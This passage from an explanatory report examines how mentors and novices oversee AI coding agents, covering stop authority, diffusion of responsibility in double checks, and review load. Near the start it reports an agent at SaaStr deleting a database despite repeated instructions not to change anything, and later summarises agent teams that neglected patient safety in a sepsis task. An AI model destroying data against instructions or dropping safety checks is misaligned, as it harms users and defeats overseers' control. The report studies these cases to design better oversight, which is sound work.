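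No study has tested these rules, and the right thresholds will depend on the work. If a threshold stops the agent too often, people will get annoyed and start approving actions without looking. It makes sense to accept many false alarms before an irreversible action and far fewer before one the team can easily undo.

Both the mentor and the novice should have the authority to stop the agent, so that neither has to wait for the other. If the rule also names one of them as the person who must act, neither can assume that the other will. The command should be short and unambiguous, such as "stop the agent", and questions should wait until afterwards. In SaaStr's case, the agent deleted the database despite repeated written instructions not to change anything, so the mentor needs a control that removes the agent's access, not just another prompt.

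A novice who expects a bad evaluation for stopping will hesitate, as the trainee on flight 214 did. An organisation can make stopping easier by treating false alarms as normal and asking for an explanation when someone passes a threshold without stopping, even if no harm followed. Otherwise the team may learn that it can safely ignore thresholds, as pilots do when they continue an unstable approach and land safely.

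Mentors need practice too. After the crash of Asiana Flight 214, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) called for a more experienced instructor at Asiana to observe each new instructor until the new one had shown they could do the job. Similarly, an organisation could have an experienced mentor sit in on a new mentor's first sessions. In these sessions, the agent would work on a copy of the system, with a planted fault that requires the new mentor to step in.

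## When does a second checker make both people less careful?

Each pilot on Asiana flight 214 believed that the other was responsible for abandoning the landing. Similarly, when a novice and a mentor both check an agent's work, the novice may check less carefully because the mentor will look later, and the mentor may check less carefully because the novice has already looked. Multiplying their miss rates to estimate how often both miss an error assumes that knowing about the other check doesn't change how careful each person is.

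The evidence suggests that sharing a check doesn't always make people careless. Much depends on whether they check at the same time or one after the other, how busy they are, and whether anyone can tell who checked what. This evidence comes from people who monitored machines in pairs, nurses who double-checked medicines and, most recently, teams made up only of AI agents. None of it involves a novice, a mentor and an agent together.

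### Three reasons to check less

Diffusion of responsibility is the fall in each person's effort or sense of duty when others could also act. In a classic experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, then played a recording that sounded like one of the participants having a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

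If two people each independently help 62% of the time, at least one will help about 86% of the time. For five people at 31% each, the figure is about 84%. So with two or five listeners, the victim would have been about as likely to get help as with one.

People may also try less hard because nobody can see what they contribute, which psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes experiments in which people clapped more quietly or pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone. Loafing is worse when nobody can evaluate individual contributions and when those contributions duplicate each other. A mentor who knows that checking is part of the job can still loaf if a careless check looks the same as a careful one.

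A person may also check less because they believe the other has already checked. This can be sensible, since a mentor who knows that the novice tested refunds properly can spend the time on something else. It goes wrong when the novice tested them badly or not at all. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes nurses who deliberately skipped the second check when the risk seemed low or when they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy.

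Distinguishing these causes is useful because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, showing the mentor exactly what the novice checked corrects a mistaken belief but also gives the mentor a reason to do less.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Two people can leave work unchecked even if both want someone to check it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the problem in 1985 as the "volunteer's dilemma". Suppose checking costs a person c in time and effort, and each person gains b if at least one of them checks, where b is larger than c. Each person's payoff is then:

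| | The other person checks | The other person skips |
|---|---|---|
| Check | b − c | b − c |
| Skip | b | 0 |

Someone working alone gets b − c from checking and nothing from skipping, so they always check. With two people, each would rather skip if the other will check. It is stable for either the novice or the mentor to always check while the other never does. If they don't know whose job it is, they may instead end up in a mixed equilibrium, where each checks some of the time and neither can do better by changing how often.

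Let q be the probability that the other person skips. Checking gives b − c for certain, while skipping gives b(1 − q) on average. These are equal when:

q = c/b

Each person therefore skips with probability c/b, and nobody checks with probability (c/b)². If c/b is 0.3, nobody checks 9% of the time, whereas one person alone would always check. The chance that nobody checks rises to 16% with three people and approaches 30% as the group gets very large.

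The model makes four assumptions that are not quite true of a novice and a mentor. It assumes that both people have the same costs and benefits, that they care only about their own payoffs, that each chooses without knowing what the other has done, and that a single check always finds the error.

A second check has some value when the first can miss defects, but perhaps not enough. If each check independently finds 57% of defects, the second finds only about another 25% of the original total. That isn't worth it to the second person if checking takes effort equivalent to 30% of b. It may still be worth it to the organisation, which usually loses more from a missed defect than either employee does.

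The order of checking matters too, because the novice normally goes first. Suppose the mentor can see whether the novice has checked, and will check if the novice hasn't. A novice who only wants to save effort will then never check. The mentor will check all the work, and the novice will get no practice.

The mixed equilibrium also has an odd result when the two people differ. Each person's rate of skipping has to leave the other indifferent between checking and skipping, so if the mentor's time becomes more expensive, the novice skips more. This is a good reason not to treat the 9% as a forecast. The model is more useful for showing how two people who are both willing to check can both fail to do so when they are confused about whose job it is.

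Naming one responsible person removes that confusion. If both know that the mentor must check, the mentor expects the novice to skip checking, so the mentor's best choice is to check. The chance that nobody checks falls from 9% to zero, even without a penalty. But the novice now has no reason to check, which is harmless only if the mentor finds every error.

### Watching the same agent together

A mentor and a novice working together are in much the same position as two operators watching one automated system. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's decisions against the raw data. Some participants did this alone. The rest believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same decisions and that only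 the team's result would count.

Out of 144 decisions, people working alone fully checked 112 on average and people with a partner checked 85. Each pair together covered 125, counting every decision that at least one partner checked, which was not significantly more than 112. If both partners had checked as often as the people working alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137. Most of the pairs' advantage came in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone tended to check more and people with a partner slightly less.

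The automation never failed in that experiment, so it measured only how much people checked. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that also measured how many failures people found. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than one person did. Having a partner was therefore not enough by itself to make people careless.

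Crews in flight simulations also gained little from a second person. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, compared 48 students flying alone with 48 two-person crews. An automated aid failed to announce six events that needed a response and gave six wrong instructions. Everyone knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either.

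This result is harder to interpret because Skitka counted errors rather than how often people checked. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the second crew member also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so distraction may explain the result as well as loafing does. A related study with professional pilots had no one-person crews for comparison.

Skitka also tested some simple remedies. Participants whose training covered the errors people make with automated aids followed fewer wrong instructions than those with normal training (2.59 compared with 3.84). Neither telling participants that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" helped significantly. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that participants missed, which is discouraging for catching silent defects, since they are also unannounced.

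### Checking one after the other

Reviewing an agent's finished work is different, because the mentor checks after the novice. In Cymek's two experiments, people searched blurred images resembling mammograms for the letter E. They worked alone, or believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. The second inspector could see the first inspector's marks in only one of the experiments.

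| Average result | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found out of 9, marks hidden | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Targets found out of 9, marks visible | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Seconds per image, marks visible | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |

Pairs did much better than individuals in both experiments. When the marks were hidden, pairs found 71% of the targets, slightly more than two people working independently would find between them. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent less time per image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone.

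A script produced the visible marks. It marked targets correctly for the first three-quarters of the task and then stopped, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. The second row of the table shows the targets it left unmarked. Second inspectors found about as many of these as people working alone did, so trusting the marks did not clearly hurt their performance. But with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop.

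In earlier experiments that Cymek describes, participants had other tasks to do at the same time. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's results checked far less and found fewer defects, while those who couldn't see the results did not cut back. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload may explain the difference, although the experiments also differed in other ways. Mentors usually have other work to do, so they are probably more like the busy participants. Even so, the busy pairs found more defects than people working alone.

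How reliable the first checker seems also matters. In a document-checking study that Cymek summarises, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. A novice with a good agent can look like a highly reliable first reader. After seeing months of correct work, the mentor relaxes, although the novice may have done nothing to make it correct and may be unable to catch the agent's next silent defect.

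The evidence about people who check first is more encouraging. Cymek's first inspectors put in no less effort than people working alone. When they knew the second inspector would see their marks, they spent somewhat longer on each image, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *Redundant systems influences on performance*, an older experiment by Conte and Jacobs, found that a backup could strengthen or obscure accountability, depending on the backup's status.

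A novice may behave differently from these first inspectors, who worked for about an hour with a partner of similar skill. People tend to loaf more when a colleague is good at the task, and a novice may reasonably think their own check adds little to an expert's.

### When a double check becomes routine

Hospitals have decades of experience with rules that require a second person's approval. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses carried out some form of complete double check for about 93% of them.

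But only 36 of the 3,563 doses, or 1%, had an independent double check. In nearly all the others, the nurse preparing the medicine shared information that could influence the nurse checking it. For example, a nurse who says "this is 5 ml, isn't it?" has suggested the answer. A software team could have the same problem if a mentor signs off on every change but mostly just agrees with the novice's summary.

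Where the hospital required a double check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study provides very little evidence about independent checks, because it included so few, but better evidence that the usual, prompted checks don't bring a large benefit. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

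Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these than for the rest. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have decided for themselves that a check is worthwhile, or the nurses who asked for a second check may have been more careful to begin with. This evidence doesn't justify making sign-off optional, especially as novices are bad at knowing when they need it.

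Other research doesn't settle how well double checks work. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies of very uneven quality. According to Zhao and colleagues, it found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm; of its three good studies, one found a benefit, one found none and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) was more favourable, finding that in a simulation, pairs of nurses identified more errors than single nurses. But nurses in a simulation know that someone is studying them, which may make them more careful than they are on a busy ward.

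Seniority can also turn a second check into a formality. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question medicine that a senior nurse has prepared. This should matter less with agents, because the senior person usually checks the junior's work, but deference can return once the mentor has expressed an opinion. A novice who notices a problem after the mentor signs off may assume that the mentor saw it and had a good reason to accept it.

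### Can an extra checker make things worse?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, argued in 2004 that more guards could make nuclear sites less secure. One of the new guards might help a thief, each guard might leave the work to the others, and people who felt safer might take bigger risks. Cymek and colleagues describe Sagan's example of people leaving the work to others, in which each additional person lowers every individual's reliability by about 15%. Groups of two or three still do better than one person, but larger groups eventually do worse.

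How much two checkers can slacken before they do worse than one depends on how good each is alone. If two equally skilled people check independently and each would catch 57% of defects alone, both could become 40% worse before the pair caught fewer than one of them working alone. If each would catch 99% alone, a fall of just over 9% would be enough. Catch rates for silent defects are far below 99%, so two equally skilled people would have to slacken a lot before adding the second one reduced the number of defects caught.

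A novice's check can make up for much less lost effort by a mentor than an equally skilled checker's could. If the mentor's catch rate fell by 25%, as catch rates did in the monitoring experiments, the pair would miss about five more of every 100 silent defects than the mentor would alone at full effort, based on the catch rates that Dissanayake and colleagues found for beginners and advanced programmers. The 25% comes from people watching a simulated machine, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a mentor should treat a beginner's check mainly as practice for the beginner and not as a reason to check less.

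Sagan's point about risk-taking may matter as much. A novice who trusts the mentor to catch mistakes may let the agent attempt harder or more dangerous work. More defects could then escape even if the mentor catches the same share of them, because the work contains more of them.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also leave safety to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model. Its evidence is about AI agents, but it tested several remedies that organisations also use with people.

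In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the teams, a manager agent divided the project into eight parts, one for each coding agent.

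With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about 5 or less for the other two models. A small gap on one task did not guarantee a small gap on another. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

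Teams running Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to test the whole sepsis program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to attempt a fix when they did notice. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. They explained much less on the news task, where the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7. So diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis result well but may not fully explain results elsewhere.

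The agents kept to their assigned parts, which Srinivasan and colleagues point out is often what a user wants, so they were not exactly loafing. They were also dividing the work, whereas two people who check the same thing duplicate it. But a novice and a mentor can easily divide the work without noticing. If the novice's job is to deliver a feature and the mentor's is to review the code, nobody may be responsible for checking whether customers will get the right refund.

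Srinivasan and colleagues tried three forms of review: by a dedicated reviewer for each coder, by the other coders, and by the manager. None reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap on the sepsis task either. That instruction closely resembles a manager's announcement that "safety is everyone's responsibility."

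The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. The lead was one coding agent that was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to roughly the single agents' level of safety on every model. The one weaker result was on the news task, where teams running Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind the single agents.

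The lead and the specification seemed to help in different ways. Having a lead made the teams test the whole program and repair it. The specification hardly changed how often they did so, but it probably made the agents more cautious within their own parts. This is a reason for a novice and a mentor to name someone to check the whole system and also to write down what it must never do.

All the models came from one company, and people may respond to a reviewer or a job title quite differently than AI agents do. Ordinary review failed here, but that doesn't show that a mentor's review fails. The findings show that adding reviewers and making one of them responsible for the whole result are separate decisions with different effects.

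### Taking the blame for an AI's mistake

People may feel more responsible when their partner is an AI, which could work against diffusion of responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. In some versions, they imagined being that employee. The bank then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't indicate which partner had caused it.

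Participants divided responsibility between an employee and a partner on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the employee. In the first experiment, when they imagined being the employee, they gave themselves 47.8 points with an AI partner and 40.8 with a human one. Across the four experiments, the difference ranged from 7 to 14 points. It seems to arise partly because people saw the AI as less free to choose its actions. In the experiment that measured this perception, it accounted for a little under half of the effect.

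These results are consistent, but they concern blame for an imaginary mistake that has already happened. They don't show that anyone would check an AI's work more carefully. Participants also divided responsibility between only two parties. With three, a novice and a mentor can agree that the agent isn't to blame and still each think that the other is.

An experiment with a robot suggests that feeling responsible for a check doesn't guarantee doing it carefully. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had people search circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a fairly reliable robot had inspected the boards. The Psychologist reports that people working with the robot seemed to look less attentively, even though they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. They may have looked at the boards without fully processing what they saw. A mentor who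 sincerely says "I checked it" could also have looked without paying enough attention.

Research on pilots suggests a similar distinction. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for how they used automated flight systems, and found no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. More careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable made them check more.

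### Remedies that researchers have tested

Having the mentor judge the work before seeing the novice's verdict should help most when the mentor is busy. In the experiments where people did several tasks at once, second checkers became less careful when they could see a reliable partner's results, but not when they couldn't. In Cymek's image searches, where people had only one task, hiding the partner's marks gave pairs no clear advantage. Cymek also describes a study of mammogram readers in which hiding the earlier result slightly increased the number of cancers found but also led to a few more false alarms.

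A rule requiring independent checks won't be enough by itself, as the 1% figure from the children's hospital shows. The review tool could make checking independently the easier option by hiding the novice's comments and the agent's summary until the mentor has recorded a first judgement.

Making each person's checks identifiable has stronger support. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants who expected individual feedback showed no loss of effort, although they did the same task with the same kind of partner. For this to work with agents, a record would have to show what each person checked, not just two names and two ticks. The novice might write "refunded a full charge and the total was zero", and the mentor might write "read the code that controls access to customer records". The organisation could then plant a few defects and give each person feedback on what they caught.

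These two remedies can conflict, because a detailed record of the novice's checks may tempt the mentor to skip those checks. The mentor can resolve this by making a first judgement before opening the novice's record, then looking for anything that neither of them tested. Nobody has tried this sequence with novices and agents, and it takes more time than an ordinary review.

The direct evidence for naming an owner comes from AI agents, and the logic of the volunteer's dilemma supports it. It is easy to try with people, but naming only the mentor could encourage the novice to stop checking. It would be better to give the novice a few specific checks of their own and make the mentor responsible for whether the whole result is safe. People loaf less when their contribution doesn't duplicate someone else's, so the novice has more reason to do those checks properly. The mentor also needs the authority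 to change or reject any part of the work, as the safety lead had in the teams of agents.

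## What happens to oversight as one mentor takes on more novices?

A mentor who is responsible for the whole result needs time to check it, and each additional novice takes up some of that time. No published study appears to have measured how the share of errors a mentor catches changes as more novices with agents submit work. The demand on the mentor's time is easy to calculate, though, and research on robot operators, anaesthesiologists and open-source projects suggests what happens when that time runs short.

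### Review load

Review load is the number of mentor hours needed to check the work produced, divided by the number of mentor hours available:

review load = (novices × changes per novice × time per review) ÷ mentor's available time

Suppose each novice submits four agent-made changes a day, each review takes 30 minutes, and the mentor spends an eight-hour day on reviews. Each novice then needs two hours of review a day, a quarter of the mentor's time.

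The mentor can fall behind well before the load reaches 100%, because a change often arrives while they are reading another one. In the simplest model of a queue, with one mentor and changes arriving at random, the average wait before a review starts is:

mean wait = time per review × load ÷ (1 − load)

| Novices | Changes a day | Review load | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 10 minutes |
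| 2 | 8 | 50% | 0.5 hours |
| 3 | 12 | 75% | 1.5 hours |
| 4 | 16 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Adding a third novice increases the mentor's workload by half but triples the wait for review. With four novices, the mentor could keep up only if changes arrived perfectly evenly, because idle time in quiet periods can't be made up later. With five, 20 changes arrive each day and the mentor can review 16, so about 20 are waiting after a five-day week.

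The model assumes that changes arrive independently, that review times vary widely around the half-hour average, and that the mentor reviews changes in the order they arrive. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, the waits would be half as long. But changes may arrive in bunches, particularly if novices leave their agents running overnight. If three novices' 12 changes are all waiting when the mentor starts work, the mean wait is 2.75 hours, even though the load is still 75%.

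The least realistic assumption is that the mentor does nothing but review. A mentor who has half the day for review uses 100% of that time with two novices. If a quarter of all reviews end in rework and another review of the same length, each change needs 1.33 reviews on average, and three novices fill an eight-hour day.

Without agents, a long review queue partly limits its own growth, because a novice waiting for feedback often can't start the next task. A novice with an agent can start another task while waiting, which adds to the queue.

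### What gives way

When there is more work than the mentor can review, changes wait longer, the mentor reads them less carefully, or some take effect unread. Delays are the easiest to notice, since novices complain and deadlines slip, but shallow review is much harder to see. A mentor with six novices can get through all 24 changes in eight hours by spending 20 minutes on each instead of 30, and the record of 24 approvals won't show that the reviews were shorter.

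Those ten minutes may matter, since people in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the silent defect. Dissanayake and colleagues also found in interviews that people under time pressure put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the agent had produced the output.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which repeated requests for approval tire reviewers until they approve by reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. A rule that sends every AI-assisted change by a junior to a senior for approval, like the one the Financial Times reported at Amazon, would produce many such requests.

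Many software teams report being short of review time. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders…* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in the answers.

In the survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said the number of changes each developer submits had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said changes had become larger. These increases multiply, so if the number of changes and the time per review both rise by 25%, the review load rises by 56%. That would take the mentor with three novices from 75% to 117%.

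Respondents also described shallow review, which a queue can hide. Although 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail. Another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests, and this finds no silent defects. Only 22% said their organisation tracks defects that reach customers, so most of these organisations would have trouble telling whether faster reviews were letting more errors through.

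Some changes get no review. Osmani (2026), a software engineer, reports in *Agentic Code Review* on data from 22,000 developers collected by Faros AI, another company that sells to software teams. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, and changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. If the second figure is a count, part of the rise comes from having more changes to merge. Osmani thinks reviews were missed because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone decided to stop reviewing. Teams with disciplined engineering practices did no better than the rest.

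These figures cover developers in general and don't separate mentors from other reviewers. A mentor's reviews probably take longer than most, because a mentor also has to explain problems to the novice.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

Researchers who study robots have a formula for the number of robots one person can handle, which Olsen and Goodrich call the fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. It depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring its performance back up.

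fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the operator can attend to four others in the meantime, so the fan-out is five.

The same formula works for a mentor if a novice and their agent take the place of the robot. In the earlier example, each novice needs a 30-minute review every two hours, so the neglect time is 90 minutes and the fan-out is four. The formula leaves the mentor no spare time, so four is also the number of novices that brings the review load to 100%. Fan-out is therefore the maximum number of novices, and a sensible number is lower.

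Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, estimated how much lower. They added the time a machine spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another machine or because the operator hasn't noticed that this one needs help:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each novice's work waits an hour for the mentor, the fan-out in the example falls from four to two.

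Cummings and Mitchell based their estimates on a simulation in which one operator supervised four highly automated military drones. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. Even when the automation left operators to handle only the exceptions, it fell by 36%. A mentor who relies on novices to call may have the same problem.

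In several studies, operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the mentor in the example should take two novices, because a third would bring the load to 75%. Reviewing code is different from directing drones, so 70% is only a rough guide, but it is a better starting point than 100%.

Interaction time also probably rises with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator has to remember what each robot is doing, which takes more effort with every robot added. A mentor with six novices has to recall six tasks and the earlier decisions in each, so reviewing the sixth novice's work may take longer than it would if that novice were the only one.

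Neglect time is hard to measure for agents. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that seems to be approaching its target quickly but is heading into a dead end. Similarly, an agent that has introduced a silent defect can pass its tests even though its work is already below standard. An organisation that measures how long agents run before somebody notices a problem will therefore overestimate how long it can safely leave them alone. Better agents don't remove the difficulty. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that greater autonomy encourages organisations to give each person more systems to supervise, and can also leave that person less time to intervene.

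Olsen and Goodrich also suggest finding the fan-out by experiment, adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. An organisation could similarly plant known defects in novices' work and add novices one at a time. If the mentor catches a smaller share of the defects after the third novice joins, two is probably the limit for that mentor and that kind of work.

### One anaesthesiologist, several operations

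Operating theatres provide evidence about actual harm. In the US, one anaesthesiologist often directs the anaesthesia for several operations at once, while another anaesthesia clinician stays with each patient. In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, Burns and colleagues (2022) analysed major surgery on 578,815 adults at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They matched patients on health, operation and hospital, then compared them by how many operations their anaesthesiologist was covering.

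| Average number of operations covered at once | Patients | Died within 30 days or had a major complication | Adjusted odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | 1 (reference) |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 |

If the higher ratio caused the whole difference between the first and last rows, about one patient in 145 was seriously harmed because the anaesthesiologist was covering three to four operations instead of one to two. That risk is small for any one patient, but across a health system it would mean many people harmed. The risk also rose gradually, so a hospital that added one operation at a time might not notice the increase at any step.

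The study is observational, so its estimate could be biased in either direction. Sachin Kheterpal, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Michigan, says in the university's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that anaesthesiologists think they should cover four rooms only when it seems safe. If they follow that principle, their patients at high ratios are healthier than the records show, and the real effect is larger than the estimate. But anaesthesiologists may also cover more rooms on days when the whole hospital is short of staff, and other shortages could then cause some of the harm.

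The study focused on operations with a certified nurse anaesthetist and little involvement by residents, so the people under supervision were fully qualified, not novices. Novices depend more on their supervisor, so a higher ratio could well affect them more, but these data can't show that.

Supervision ratios may matter mainly because several people need the expert at the same moment. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions of Anesthetics*, examined a year of records from 24 operating rooms in Philadelphia. They identified the periods when an anaesthesiologist should be with the patient, such as when the patient goes under and wakes up. Then they calculated how often, for at least five minutes, there would be too few anaesthesiologists to cover all of these periods at once.

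This would have happened on 35% of days with two rooms per anaesthesiologist and on 99% with three. Nearly all the peaks came by 8 a.m., when many operations start together. When that early period and staff breaks were excluded, the figures fell to zero with two rooms and 14% with three. Staggering the first operations would therefore help a lot. A mentor could similarly give each novice a different time of day to submit work.

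Epstein and Dexter called these shortages "supervision lapses", and other anaesthesiologists objected. In a letter to the journal, Abouleish and Stead pointed out that the study had modelled overlaps and had not observed any lapse in care. In practice, a team can delay an operation until the anaesthesiologist is free. This fair criticism makes the result more useful for mentors, because novices' changes can usually wait too. The calculation shows how often someone would have to wait, and the harm depends on whether they wait or go ahead alone.

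The calculation also assumed that any free anaesthesiologist could help in any room. In the simple model, this kind of sharing shortens waits considerably. Changes wait an average of 90 minutes when two mentors have three novices each, but about 39 minutes when the mentors share one queue for all six novices, with no more mentor time. However, Epstein and Dexter acknowledge that substituting one anaesthesiologist for another may lead to worse care for complex patients. Similarly, a mentor who doesn't know the system could miss a defect that the usual mentor would recognise, so sharing suits routine changes best.

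Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays an anaesthesiologist for medically directing no more than four operations at once. For each patient, the anaesthesiologist must carry out seven duties, including planning the anaesthesia, taking part in its most demanding stages and staying available for emergencies. The limit drops to two operations when the anaesthesiologist is training residents, according to Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a company that administers Medicare claims.

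These rules are conditions for payment, so they don't show that four is safe. But an organisation could copy their lower limit for trainees and the way they specify what the supervisor must do for each patient. A ratio of one mentor to four novices means little unless the organisation also states what the mentor must do for each novice.

Other research on anaesthesiologists gives less reason to worry about workload. Dexter, Hindman and colleagues (2024), in *Patient and Operational Factors Do Not Substantively Affect the Annual Departmental Quality…*, conclude that these factors make no substantial difference to the quality of a department's supervision over a year. But an annual average for a whole department can hide short daily periods of poor supervision. A study summarised by OR Manager found that anaesthesiologists who worked more clinical hours a week did not supervise better. Weekly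 hours don't measure how many people need an anaesthesiologist at once, so neither result is strong evidence that ratios don't matter.

### When newcomers produce more, experts review more

Open-source software projects divide labour similarly, since anyone can submit changes but a few experienced people review most of them. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied what happened to 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft after GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in June 2021. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python. The researchers compared projects and contributors using those languages with those using other languages, such as Java and C++, from a year before the release to a year after it.

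The researchers divided 1,699 contributors into four groups by their activity before Copilot's release. After the release, the least active quarter submitted 17.7% more changes for review. The most active quarter, whom the researchers call core contributors, reviewed 6.5% more changes and made 19% fewer commits (saved pieces of their own work). For the same number of submissions, changes also needed 2.4% more rework before projects accepted them.

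Xu, Medappa and colleagues interpret this as AI shifting a burden onto experts. The direction of the results fits that explanation, but the amounts don't fit well. They estimate that the average core contributor did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten extra reviews could hardly take as much time as 164 commits, so something else probably explains much of the drop in commits. For example, core contributors might have spent more time helping newcomers outside formal reviews, or Copilot might have led them to make fewer, larger commits.

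The study is also limited evidence about novices with agents. The researchers couldn't see who used Copilot, and the least active contributors weren't necessarily novices. The Copilot of 2021 mostly suggested code as people typed, while agents now carry out whole tasks and can produce far more work for experts to review. Measuring the size of that effect would take a newer study.

According to Xu, Medappa and colleagues, the open-source project cURL stopped paying people to report security flaws in January 2026, after AI-generated reports took up reviewers' time without revealing real problems. A mentor can't shut out their own novices in this way, so an organisation has to limit the work before it reaches the mentor.

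### Counting people or counting work

A supervision ratio, the number of novices one mentor supervises at once, is a poor measure of review load when each novice can run several agents. If each agent produces four changes a day and each change still takes 30 minutes to review, every agent adds two hours of review a day.

| Novices | Agents per novice | Changes a day | Review hours needed | Review load |
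|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 8 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 36 | 18 | 225% |

One novice running four agents takes up as much of a mentor's day as four novices running one agent each. An organisation that limits mentors to three novices each could still give a mentor more than twice the work they can review, because novices can run more agents without changing the ratio of novices to mentors.

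A novice can also oversee only so many agents at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent's stream of information often demands more than users can manage. If a novice who could barely follow one agent now runs three, the mentor will receive more changes, and the novice will have checked each one less. Each review should then take the mentor longer than the fixed 30 minutes assumed in the table.

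More output doesn't necessarily mean more useful work either. Osmani cites data from GitClear, a company that measures developers' productivity, in which daily AI users produced around four times as much code as non-users but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. Because the two figures use different comparisons, they don't show that most of the extra code was useless, but a mentor still has to review all of it to find out which parts are useful.

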